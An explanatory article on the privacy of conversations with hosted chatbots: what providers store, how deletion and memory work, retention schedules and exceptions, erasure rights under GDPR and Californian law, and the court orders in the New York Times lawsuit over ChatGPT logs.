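# Data privacy for users of hosted chatbots: deletion, accounts and the confidentiality of what users type

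## How a hosted chatbot handles a conversation

A hosted chatbot is a program that people use through a website or an app, while the language model that writes the replies runs on the servers of a company called the provider. ChatGPT, from OpenAI, is the best known. Claude, from Anthropic, and Gemini, from Google, work the same way. Every question and attached file has to travel to the provider's servers before the chatbot can reply, whereas a word processor on a laptop can open a document without anyone else seeing it.

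People send chatbots medical results, draft contracts, payroll tables and accounts of their marriages, although providers advise against some of this. OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review or use. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) makes nearly the same request, and Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* lists health records, bank details, passwords and confidential business documents as things to be careful with. How much caution makes sense depends on where the text goes once it is sent and whom the user is worried about.

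### From the device to the reply

Suppose a woman pastes a biopsy report into a chat window and asks what it means. Her browser sends the report and the question to the provider, along with a session token, a string of characters the server uses to identify her account. It also sends data she didn't type. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists the internet address, the browser type, the device's identifiers, and the date and time of the request. The company estimates her general location from the internet address.

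The browser encrypts all of this before sending it, using TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard protocol for secure websites. For business data, OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* specifies TLS 1.2 or higher. Whoever runs the café's wireless network can see that she is connected to a chatbot and roughly how much data passes, but cannot read the report. TLS protects the data only in transit. The server that receives it removes the encryption, and that server may not belong to the provider. For the American and European regional addresses of its API (which other companies' software uses to reach the model), OpenAI relies on the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests inside the chosen region.

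Next, the provider's software assembles the full input. Microsoft describes the models it hosts as stateless, meaning that they keep no prompts or replies after handling a request. A stateless model can follow a conversation only because the software resends the earlier messages at every turn, so somebody has to store them. Google uses the last 24 hours of chat as context even for users who have turned off saved activity. The software may also add the user's standing instructions, facts remembered from old chats, passages from uploaded files or material from a connected mailbox.

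Automatic filters check what users type and what the chatbot replies. On Microsoft's service, they screen both for harmful content in real time. A separate monitoring system looks for patterns of abuse. If it finds signs of abuse, it can send a sample of the customer's text to an AI reviewer and, if necessary, to a human reviewer.

The model converts the text into numbers and computes the reply one fragment at a time. OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours on the machine that computed them, so that a later prompt with the same opening takes less computation. The provider then sends the reply to the woman's browser under TLS and stores the exchange on disk as part of the conversation history in her account.

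### Why encryption keeps out outsiders but not the provider

The provider adds a second layer of protection, encryption at rest, when it stores the conversation on disk. OpenAI and Microsoft both use AES-256, a standard cipher with a 256-bit key, for the business data they store. Someone who steals the disk can't read the text, but the provider ordinarily can because it holds the key. Its software needs the key to decrypt the text whenever the user reopens the chat or asks a follow-up question.

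Messaging apps can use end-to-end encryption to keep the company that runs them from reading messages, because the company only passes them along. When someone writes to a hosted chatbot, the company running the model is the recipient, so end-to-end encryption doesn't hide the messages from it.

Customers of Workspace, Google's office suite for organisations, can encrypt files on their own side. Google (2026) states that no Google system or employee then has the technical means to read them. Gemini cannot read them either, and Google suggests the feature as one way to keep Gemini away from sensitive material. Some of OpenAI's business customers control their own encryption keys, which gives them more power over stored data, but the model still needs readable text to produce an answer. Trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor, are meant to let the model work on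 readable text while hiding it even from the machine's operator.

### The copies one conversation leaves

The chat history a user sees is one of several copies. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives separate retention periods for the chat in back-end storage, the version in the company's training pipelines, chats that its safety systems flag, the scores those systems assign, and anything a user submits as feedback. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy (reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares successive versions of company policies), the company may store another copy of an entire conversation if the user rates one reply with a thumbs up or down.

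| Copy | What it holds | An instance |
|---|---|---|
| Account history | Prompts, files and replies as the user sees them | The list of past chats in ChatGPT |
| Safety log | Text kept for detecting abuse, often with automatic scores | OpenAI logs API use by default, and the logs may contain prompts and replies |
| Backup | A spare copy in case a system fails | Google gives system failure as one reason for storing even temporary chats |
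| Memory entry | Facts or summaries from past chats, for use in later ones | OpenAI lets users delete memories and chats separately |
| Feedback record | A rating or comment, plus the text around it | With saved activity off, Google still collects the last 24 hours of chats along with a user's feedback |
| Training set | Conversations stripped of names and account links | Anthropic keeps these from users who allow it |
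| Analytics record | Times, features and devices, usually without the words | Google keeps figures on how often someone uses Gemini until that person deletes the account |

Few conversations leave all seven. If the woman with the biopsy report has turned off training and memory, rates no responses and triggers no filter, the account history, a backup and some analytics may be most of what is kept. Connected services add to this. When a chatbot fetches an email from a linked mailbox, the email becomes part of the conversation, as PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reports of Claude. Whatever the chatbot sends to an outside service falls under that service's own rules.

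Nearly everything the public knows about these copies comes from the providers' own descriptions, which outsiders cannot easily check against the systems themselves.

### Four questions inside the word "privacy"

Somebody who asks whether a chatbot is private may want to know any of these:

- Does the provider keep the conversation? Keeping means holding a copy on any system, for any purpose, including copies the user cannot see.
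- Does the provider train on it, that is, use it to adjust future models?
- Can people read it? These would be the provider's staff or its contractors. A filter that scans text automatically is not a reader in this sense, though it can bring a chat to a reader's attention.
- Can outsiders get it, whether by court order, theft, a stolen password or a careless link?

Choosing to save chats often doesn't determine whether they are used to train models, so providers offer separate settings. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* explains how ChatGPT users can keep saving their chats while opting out of having new ones used for training.

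The phrase "not trained on" causes the most harmful confusion, because a chat can be excluded from training and still be stored and read by people. A man might open a temporary chat in Gemini, which stays out of his history, and ask about the signs of a relapse into drinking. Google does not train its models on temporary chats, but it keeps them with the user's account for 72 hours. It also uses them to protect itself, its users and the public, and says that human reviewers help with this. A stranger may therefore read his question, and a court could ask for the stored copy during those three days.

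Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in, but by default it still generates abuse-monitoring logs for all API use. Customers who want their text kept out of those logs need OpenAI's approval for a special arrangement. One such arrangement is zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep prompts and replies after processing them, with listed exceptions.

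The four questions are not fully independent, however. Nobody can later read, steal, demand or train on a conversation if no copy of it survives. Retention therefore limits how a conversation can be used or exposed later, and a promise not to train on conversations does not by itself change how long they are kept.

### Consumer plans, business plans and the API

A provider can make quite different privacy promises for the same model, depending on the type of account. A consumer plan is an individual's account under the provider's privacy policy, while a business plan is an organisation's account under a contract. The API usually comes under business terms too.

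Some paid chatbot subscriptions are still consumer plans. OpenAI treats ChatGPT Plus and Pro like the free version, with training on until the user switches it off. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), training is off by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, the other business plans and the API. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* makes a similar division, with the Free, Pro and Max plans under the consumer policy and the Team and Enterprise plans and the developer platform under commercial terms. The consumer policy therefore applies to a professional who uses a personal Max account for client work.

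Many people use an API without knowing it. A shop's help assistant or a diet app may pass what users type to a model provider. Two companies then handle the text, and the app's maker is the provider's customer. The provider is not always the company that developed the model. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud and states that customers' prompts there are not available to OpenAI.

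The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between a *controller*, which decides why and how personal data is processed, and a *processor*, which handles the data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions. OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as controller for consumers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The company therefore sets its own purposes for using their data, which include research, new features, fraud prevention and, on the Free and Go plans, advertising. It needs a legal basis for these purposes, such as the user's consent or the company's legitimate interests, but it does not need instructions from the user.

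OpenAI's role changes when the customer is a business. Under a data processing addendum in force since January 2026, it acts as a processor and agrees to process the customer's personal data only on the customer's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise (OpenAI, 2025). If an employee asks OpenAI to erase her data, OpenAI refers the request to her employer and does not answer it without the employer's authorisation. The employer is also responsible for settings such as retention periods, can object to new subcontractors, and can have the data returned or deleted when the contract ends. As a "service provider", a comparable category in Californian law, OpenAI also agrees not to sell the customer's data.

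The addendum counts the contract itself, along with whatever the customer selects in the product's settings, as the customer's "instructions", so the provider will often have drafted most of them. The provider's legal role also doesn't change how its systems handle the text. A processor's servers decrypt it just as a controller's do, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same maximum retention period for flagged business chats as for flagged consumer chats. A business customer does gain a provider it can hold to a contract, and better defaults on training.

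### Protection from whom

A measure that protects chats from one party may not protect them from another. Contracts and settings restrict what the provider may do as a company, such as training on a chat, but they don't physically prevent it from doing so. Individual employees and contractors are a separate risk because they can snoop in breach of the company's rules. OpenAI limits access to authorised people with a listed reason, such as investigating abuse or answering a support request, and says that it logs every access.

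Courts and police can order the provider to hand over the data it has, and they do not need to break the encryption because the provider holds the keys. Encryption at rest protects stored conversations from a thief who steals a disk, but not from one who logs in with the user's password and sees the same history the user does.

Business plans can expose what people type to their employers. OpenAI's policy states that administrators of a ChatGPT business account can access members' content. OpenAI may also tell an employer when someone opens their own account with a work email address. Google gives administrators audit logs of Gemini use and warns people with work or school accounts that they may not be able to see how long their chats are kept. A law firm's contract can keep its drafts out of training while still letting the firm read an associate's questions about divorce.

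Other users can also receive information from a conversation, whether or not the person typing meant to share it. When someone types into a small app that another person built with Gemini's Canvas feature, the app's creator receives the data and, Google notes, can save it elsewhere. Parents who link their account to a teenager's ChatGPT account can receive alerts about serious safety concerns.

TLS is most effective at hiding conversations from network observers, such as an internet provider or the owner of a wireless hotspot. They can still see the size and timing of the encrypted traffic, and a reply streamed in small fragments gives them many sizes and timings to observe.

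## What deleting a conversation removes, and when

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the list on their screen at once. Copies on the provider's servers take longer to remove, and some can last for years. Companies use the word "deletion" for four different events, so a promise about one may not cover the others.

### Four events with one name

Deleting a chat first removes it from the user's list, while the stored copies remain. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account view immediately and neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can recover it, but OpenAI may take up to 30 days to erase the data. Archiving a chat also removes it from the main list but doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it.

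Removal from live systems means erasing the conversation from the databases that the product runs on. Google says the whole process takes about two months, which often includes a recovery period of up to a month in case someone deleted the data by accident. Each storage system has its own procedure and may need several passes to confirm that nothing remains. On Google Cloud, the company's hosting service for businesses, deleting a project sends a signal to every product that may hold its data. Google then waits for the products to acknowledge the signal and resends it if necessary.

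Backup copies of a chat last longer than the live copy, because deleting the chat doesn't remove it from backups already made. Removing single records from old backups is laborious, so companies commonly wait for the whole backup to expire. Google allows up to six months for this but doesn't make clear whether that period starts when the user presses delete or when the live copy is removed. OpenAI mentions backups only for files in ChatGPT's Library, a separate store for uploads, where a copy may last up to 30 additional days.

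The last event is unlinking, in which the provider removes the link between a conversation and an account but keeps the text. OpenAI exempts text it has already de-identified in this way from its 30-day limit. xAI (2025), which makes the Grok chatbot, has the same exemption and extends it to text it has "pseudoanonymized". This presumably means pseudonymised, where a code replaces the name and anyone with the key can reverse the change.

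These deletion periods are hard to compare. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give 30 days and Google gives six months, but of the four only Google gives a general figure for backups. Anthropic promises to clear its "back-end storage systems" within 30 days but doesn't specify whether those include backups. Google may take longer to delete conversations, or it may be describing more of the process.

### The current promises

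The table below covers individuals' accounts as of late 2026. Most entries come from the providers' own help pages and policies. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) gives the same 30 days for a closed account as for a single chat. xAI's privacy policy of May 2026, as quoted by ConductAtlas, repeats the 30 days given in the company's older consumer FAQ. The 90 days for Meta come from its general terms, also as quoted by ConductAtlas. Meta recently added temporary chats, which it announced in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*.

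| Provider | The user deletes a chat | Automatic deletion of saved chats | Temporary chats | The user closes the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Off the screen at once, off its systems within 30 days | None | Up to 30 days | Chats go within 30 days |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Off the screen at once, off back-end storage within 30 days | None stated | No period stated | No period stated |
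| Google (Gemini) | Off the screen at once, off live systems in about two months, out of backups in up to six | After 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or never | 72 hours | Same stages as for a chat; usage figures go too |
| Microsoft (personal Copilot) | Possible at any time; no period stated for the servers | After 18 months | Apparently none | No period stated |
| Meta (Meta AI) | The user no longer sees the chat; up to 90 days under the general terms | None stated | No copy on Meta's servers | Up to 90 days |
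| xAI (Grok) | Within 30 days | None | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |

The automatic column matters most for users who never delete anything. A question typed into ChatGPT four years ago is still in the account unless the user deleted it, whereas Google and Microsoft would have deleted it after 18 months by default.

Meta's entries are the weakest. Its instructions for "Delete all chats and media" describe only what the user will stop seeing. The 90-day clause in the general terms applies to "content", and it isn't obvious that this includes a private exchange with a chatbot. Even if it does, ConductAtlas quotes an exception for technical limitations, under which Meta completes the deletion "as soon as technically feasible". ConductAtlas also quotes the privacy policy, which sets no fixed retention periods because Meta decides them case by case. Meta is more definite about customers who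 chat with a business through its AI. They can type a reset command, and Meta states that this deletes the current conversation for the customer, the business and Meta itself.

Business accounts follow different schedules. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu decide how long their organisation's chats are kept, and OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days. Anthropic automatically deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them, unless the customer uses a storage feature, the customer has agreed to a different period, or a legal or safety exception applies.

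### What a temporary chat adds

A temporary chat in ChatGPT can stay on OpenAI's servers for up to 30 days, the same as an ordinary chat that the user deletes immediately. But the user doesn't have to remember to delete a temporary chat, and OpenAI neither trains on it nor draws new memories from it. According to OpenAI, saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which follows her usual settings and stays until she deletes it, so she can lose these advantages by accident.

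Temporary chats shorten retention much more in Gemini, from about two months to 72 hours. Google describes the 72 hours as the time it keeps the chat "with your account", and gives no separate figure for backups of temporary chats. Activity in the incognito mode of Perplexity, a search chatbot, expires after 24 hours, according to the British consumer organisation Which?. Meta's Incognito Chat in WhatsApp goes furthest. Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations* reports that Meta stores none of these conversations on its servers and that messages disappear by default.

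Copilot's entry in the table comes from a Washington Post guide that The Nightly republished. The guide reports that the personal version has no temporary chat button and suggests asking sensitive questions while logged out. It also reports no such button in Meta AI, which has since added Incognito Chat, so the guide may be out of date on Copilot too.

Logging out is not a dependable substitute for deleting a conversation. Microsoft does not train its models on logged-out users' chats, but xAI may keep an anonymous record of what such users type, and in some regions outside the European Union and the United Kingdom they cannot opt out of having it used for training. Logged-out users also have no history to delete from.

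### Copies that outlast the ordinary limit

Anthropic publishes the most exact exceptions to deletion. If its automated safety systems flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Anthropic doesn't say that a person must confirm the flag first, so a crime novelist's questions about poisons might stay on file for two years because a filter misclassified them. Its storage page also doesn't mention notifying the user, who would still see the chat disappear from her history after deleting it.

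When OpenAI bans an account or content for breaking its rules, it may keep the data to protect its services from fraud and abuse, and it sets no time limit. Google and xAI also reserve the right to keep some data longer for safety or security, without saying how long. All three could therefore keep flagged chats for longer than Anthropic's seven years, although Anthropic's rule looks the harshest on paper.

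Feedback creates another long-lived copy. Anthropic keeps the data associated with a thumbs up or down for five years. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the related conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user has switched off saved activity. The copy includes uploads and data from connected apps, so if Gemini used a user's emails to produce an answer, rating that answer can preserve the contents of those emails for up to three years.

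Google's human reviewers also read some chats that nobody rated. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to reviewers at outside companies, which hides the user's identity from them. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Google says this is because the reviewed chats are no longer connected to the account.

The same thing can happen to training data. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years. OpenAI and xAI state no time limit for text they have already unlinked. Removing a conversation's influence from a finished model is a separate problem. For someone who wants to be able to delete chats later, refusing training beforehand is more effective than deleting quickly afterwards.

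Some data remains because the user deleted the wrong thing. ChatGPT saves some uploaded files in the Library, and deleting the chat doesn't delete them. A file that someone added to a project, or to a custom version of ChatGPT, remains until that person deletes the file, the project or the custom version. OpenAI deletes data from a connected app when the user deletes the chat that contains it, but disconnecting the app leaves old chats intact. Connected services also keep their own copies, so deleting a Gemini chat doesn't remove what Gemini already passed to other apps.

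A legal hold overrides all of these schedules. A court order in the New York Times lawsuit suspended OpenAI's normal deletion of most consumer chats until 26 September 2025.

### Why memory survives the conversation

Suppose that during the biopsy chat ChatGPT saves the sentence "The user is waiting for lymphoma results". OpenAI stores saved memories separately from the conversation history, so the sentence stays when she deletes the chat. The software may then supply it to the model six months later, in a conversation about holiday plans. To remove the information, she has to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which she first shared it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

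A user who wants ChatGPT to forget a fact must check every place where the fact appears, such as the memory summary, archived chats, Library files and connected apps. Deleting only the memory may not be enough, because ChatGPT may form new memories from chats that remain in the history. OpenAI may also keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.

ChatGPT's memory controls have similar names but do different things. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring the subject up less but deletes nothing at the source. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes what the summary shows but not the chats. "Reference chat history" lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations without a saved memory. Turning it off starts a 30-day deletion of the information ChatGPT has derived from those conversations, but does not delete saved memories.

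Gemini ties memory more closely to the chat. Google tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using it to personalise answers. However, instructions the user asked Gemini to save remain until she deletes them, and removing an email or photo from a connected app may not affect Gemini until days later. Turning off personalisation in Copilot removes its memories but not the conversation history. Which? lists deleting Copilot's history and deleting its memory as separate steps. Microsoft's FAQ doesn't make clear whether deleting one conversation also removes the facts Copilot took from it, so it is safer to delete both the conversation and the memory.

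### One chat, followed for three years

In this example, a user has a chat on 1 March 2027 and deletes it on 10 March. Thirty days later is 9 April. The table shows the most that could remain in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini if the rules of late 2026 still apply and there is no legal hold. The last three rows list only what the flag, the rating or the memory adds. "Open" means the published rules do not settle the question.

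| Case | 9 April 2027 | 10 March 2028 | 10 March 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training off | Nothing on live systems; backups open | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training on | ChatGPT and Claude: a de-identified copy, if the company had already made one. Gemini: probably still a live copy, and the reviewers' copy if they saw the chat | ChatGPT: the de-identified copy. Claude: open. Gemini: the reviewers' copy | ChatGPT: the de-identified copy, with no stated end. Claude: open. Gemini: the reviewers' copy, at about its limit |
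| Flagged | Claude: text and scores. ChatGPT and Gemini: open | Claude: text and scores. ChatGPT and Gemini: open | Claude: scores only. ChatGPT and Gemini: open |
| Rated | Claude: the rated conversation. Gemini: the feedback and the chat around it. ChatGPT: open | As in 2027 | Claude: the rated conversation. Gemini: at about its limit. ChatGPT: open |
| Fed memory | ChatGPT: the saved memory. Gemini: any saved instruction. Claude: open | As in 2027 | As in 2027 |

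With training off, the Gemini user has nothing to delete on 10 March, because the same setting keeps new chats out of her saved activity and the 72-hour retention period ended on 4 March. If she had left training on and deleted the chat on 10 March, the live copy could last until about 10 May and a backup until September. The backup could last until November if its six months start only when the live copy is gone.

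If training is on, much depends on whether the chat is de-identified in the nine days between writing and deleting it. OpenAI doesn't say how soon it de-identifies chats, so the user cannot know whether she deleted hers in time. Anthropic's rules are harder to reconcile. It can keep de-identified chats for five years, here until March 2032, but it also promises not to use a deleted chat to train future models. Deletion might erase the copy in the training pipeline or only exclude it from later training runs. Either way, Anthropic would need to match the deleted chat to a copy that no longer carries the user's name, and its storage page doesn't explain how it would do this.

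Anthropic can keep the text of a flagged Claude chat until around March 2029 and the scores until around March 2034. It doesn't specify whether these periods start with the message, the flag or the deletion. That makes little difference here, but it could matter for someone who deletes a chat a year after writing it. Anthropic can keep a rated chat until March 2032. The memory in ChatGPT has no end date, so it stays if the user forgets it exists.

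### The right to erasure

European law gives users a right that doesn't depend on a delete button. Article 17 of the GDPR obliges a controller to erase someone's personal data without undue delay on request if one of several grounds applies. The main ones are these:

- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws the consent that the processing relied on, and no other legal basis exists.
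- The person objects to the processing and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds to continue.
- The controller processed the data unlawfully, or another law requires their erasure.

The article makes exceptions for freedom of expression and information, legal duties, public health, archiving and research that erasure would seriously impair, and legal claims. The controller has one month to respond to a request and can extend this by two months if requests are complex or numerous. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell the person how to complain. If it erases the data, it must tell anyone it passed the data to, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

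How well the right to erasure works depends on why the provider holds the copy. Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory feature, so a user can withdraw consent and demand erasure. For improving its models, Google relies on its legitimate interests, so the user has to object, and Google can try to show that its reasons for using the data override the objection. For a flagged chat, a provider may not need one of the listed exceptions, because it can argue that it still needs the data to prevent abuse and that the first ground for erasure therefore doesn't apply.

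Getting de-identified copies deleted is harder still. The GDPR doesn't cover truly anonymous data. It treats pseudonymised data as personal data, but under Article 11 a controller that can show it is unable to identify the person need not carry out an erasure request unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. A user who remembers her exact words could give them to the company to search for, but the regulation doesn't specify how thoroughly the company must search. A husband who appears in his wife's chats also has rights over the data about him, but he would need to know the data exist before he could use those rights.

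The United States has no general federal right to deletion. California's Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them, and gives the business 45 days, or 90 with an extension. The exceptions include security, fixing errors, legal duties and internal uses that the consumer would reasonably expect. The state's regulations accept de-identification as compliance, so a provider could satisfy a request by unlinking the text from the user and keeping it. They also let a business put off deleting data from backups until it next restores or uses them. Virginia and many other states have similar laws, which let people appeal a refusal and usually also cover data about them that a company obtained elsewhere. A Californian whose request is refused or ignored can complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general, but generally can't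 sue over it.

Some providers publish counts of the deletion requests they receive. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) records 751,976 requests worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed 739,248 "in whole or in part" and denied 12,728, or 1.7 per cent. The figures don't separate full deletions from partial ones. OpenAI says it denied some requests because it could not verify the account. The average response took less than 72 hours, but removal may take 30 days, so many of those responses probably confirmed only that deletion had begun. xAI reports that its privacy team received 65 deletion requests from Californians in 2025 and denied none. That count excludes deletions people made themselves in the app.

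### What a user can check afterwards

A user can check that the chat is gone from her history and look through her saved memories, files and connected apps. She can also ask ChatGPT or Gemini what it remembers about her. If the answer doesn't mention anything from the deleted chat, that is weak evidence that nothing was kept, because OpenAI warns that the memory summary may leave things out and that the sources listed under a reply may not show everything that shaped it.

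She can also request a copy of her data after the 30 days have passed. If the deleted chat turns up, something has gone wrong. If it doesn't, the company no longer finds it under her account, but an unlinked copy could still remain with a reviewer or in a training pipeline. OpenAI keeps an audit record of each erasure request so that it can verify that it complied, but the record stays with the company. A European data protection authority can demand such evidence and inspect the systems, so a complaint can lead to checks that the user cannot make herself.

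In July 2026, a security researcher found that Grok Build, a coding tool from xAI (by then called SpaceXAI), was uploading much more of its customers' code than it needed. The uploads then appeared to stop without anyone installing an update. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company promised that all the user data it had received up to then would be "completely and utterly deleted". The researcher had detected the uploads from outside the company, but customers had no comparable way to check the deletion. Axios noted that developers whose code contained passwords or API keys might still have to replace them, because someone might have seen them before the files were erased.

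## Courts, police and buyers of the company

In the United States, a company that faces a lawsuit, or has good reason to expect one, must stop destroying material that could serve as evidence. Lawyers call this suspension of normal deletion a legal hold. The duty begins without a court order, as soon as the company knows, or should know, that the material may matter. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic evidence that a company should have kept but lost. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair that harm. If the company meant to keep the evidence from its opponent, the judge can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable to the company.

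A contract with customers can't release a company from this duty, so deletion promises include an exception for it. OpenAI reserves the right to keep deleted chats beyond its usual 30 days for legal or security reasons, and its team, enterprise and standard API terms include a similar exception. Its zero data retention terms don't, and OpenAI says there is no stored text to preserve under them. The exception doesn't limit how many people a hold can affect or how long it can last. In 2025, a hold in one copyright case affected most of ChatGPT's users.

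### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and other publishers followed, including the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting. They accuse OpenAI of copying millions of articles to train its models and of letting ChatGPT reproduce those articles for people who haven't paid for them. The second accusation made users' conversations relevant evidence.

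In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep everything. Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge who supervises the exchange of evidence, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do this without an order, and the publishers had sent figures suggesting that the number of deleted chats was significant. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Output logs record what users typed and what ChatGPT replied. The order applied from that day on, even if the user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

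OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider on 15 May, and she declined the next day. Her second *Order* (2025) repeats a hypothetical from the January hearing. Suppose someone who reads Times articles through ChatGPT without paying hears about the lawsuit and deletes his chats. If people like him delete more than others do, the remaining chats will understate how often ChatGPT is used this way, and careful sampling won't correct the error.

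OpenAI (2025) took its objections to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case. It argued that the publishers had no evidence that anyone deleted chats to cover their tracks, and that this theory made no sense for the API, whose customers can't delete individual logs. It also argued that the publishers had implicitly admitted that at least 99.994 per cent of the data had nothing to do with their claims. The publishers doubted OpenAI's complaint about burden, replying that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations in the ordinary course of business, MediaPost reported. Stein rejected the objections in late June, according to Ashley Belanger at Ars Technica.

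OpenAI had the stronger argument about the API. Consumer chats were harder for the court, because it could find out whether deleted chats differed from the rest only by looking at some, and OpenAI was erasing them on its normal schedule. A short hold while the two sides compared samples was easier to defend than an open-ended one, and Wang ordered such a comparison at the end of May.

The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, along with API customers who had no zero data retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API traffic under zero data retention. Because Team was covered, paying for a business account was not enough to be exempt; the exemption depended on the contract. For Enterprise, the publishers report that OpenAI denied having "possession, custody, or control" of the logs, which is the legal test for what a party must hand over.

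The hold on new deletions ended on 26 September 2025. The two sides agreed the terms in *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), which Wang approved on 9 October. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan's *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving data from certain accounts, which an appendix identifies by domain.

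The European exception is probably due in part to the GDPR. Under its right to erasure, a company can cite a legal duty as grounds for keeping data only if the duty comes from European Union or member state law, so an order from a New York court doesn't qualify. The company could try to rely on the separate exception for legal claims, but it would have to explain why those claims required millions of unrelated people's chats.

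OpenAI describes the remaining data as a limited set from April to September 2025. The set presumably starts a month before the order because of the 30-day deletion period, which meant that chats users deleted in mid-April were still on the servers on 13 May. The company says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the data, and only to meet legal obligations. It gave no date for erasing the data when it explained this in October 2025.

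### Twenty million conversations for the publishers

The hold only required OpenAI to keep data. A separate dispute, over what OpenAI had to show the publishers, extended to chats that users had never tried to delete.

According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. In July the publishers asked for 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, stripped of identifying details, and the publishers accepted this as a first step. In October, according to the National Law Review, OpenAI proposed instead to run keyword searches and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

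Searching only for newspaper text would have been more private for most users, but Wang rejected that option in November because conversations that contain no news articles also bear on OpenAI's main defence, fair use. American copyright law permits some unlicensed copying, depending partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. A judge deciding whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers may want to know what people mostly use it for, and a search for newspaper text would miss conversations about things like recipes and homework.

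OpenAI appealed to Stein and argued that the scale of the disclosure could not be reconciled with the rule that discovery must be proportionate (OpenAI, 2025). The publishers, who call themselves News Plaintiffs in court, dismissed the privacy concern as "simply a pretext" (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Wang refused to reconsider and said that OpenAI would not have spent time and money de-identifying all 20 million conversations if it never meant to produce them.

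Stein upheld her ruling on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he relied on three protections for users, namely the reduction to 20 million logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting what the publishers may do with the material. OpenAI had asked for a narrower method, but Stein noted that it had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

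OpenAI first delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed on 22 January, but the publishers complain that it still hides some of their names and web addresses. Heavy redaction protects users but also removes evidence against OpenAI, so one can't infer the company's motive from the number of redactions.

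OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations, so the sample contains well under one per cent of them, but someone with a thousand saved chats could easily have one in it. Anthropic was also willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in a lawsuit of its own, which OpenAI says both Wang and the Times cited.

Deleting a chat early enough kept it out of the sample. More than a million of the conversations first selected had been deleted before OpenAI could deliver them, and it substituted others. The publishers present this as misconduct.

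### The motion for sanctions

On 9 July 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for destroying and hiding evidence. Their brief gives one side's case, and many of the important passages are blacked out. It alleges that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer logs on at least 24 occasions, making them unsearchable, and that it destroyed nearly all its API logs. It also alleges that OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer conversations that users had deleted or had chosen not to save, and that deletions continued after the order of 13 May.

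OpenAI told users in its privacy policy that it would do much of this. The publishers answer that the duty to preserve evidence began when the Times sued in December 2023, and that a company can't use its ordinary deletion schedule as an excuse after that. OpenAI replies that it described its retention practices to the Times's lawyers in February 2024 and heard no objection for ten months. The dates also matter for the deletions from the 20 million sample, because the general hold on new deletions ended in September 2025 and OpenAI didn't deliver the sample until December.

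The brief slightly overstates how much of the sample OpenAI deleted or replaced. It puts the total at 10 per cent, but the figures it gives, 5 per cent for deletions and 731,402 conversations for a processing error, add up to about 9 per cent.

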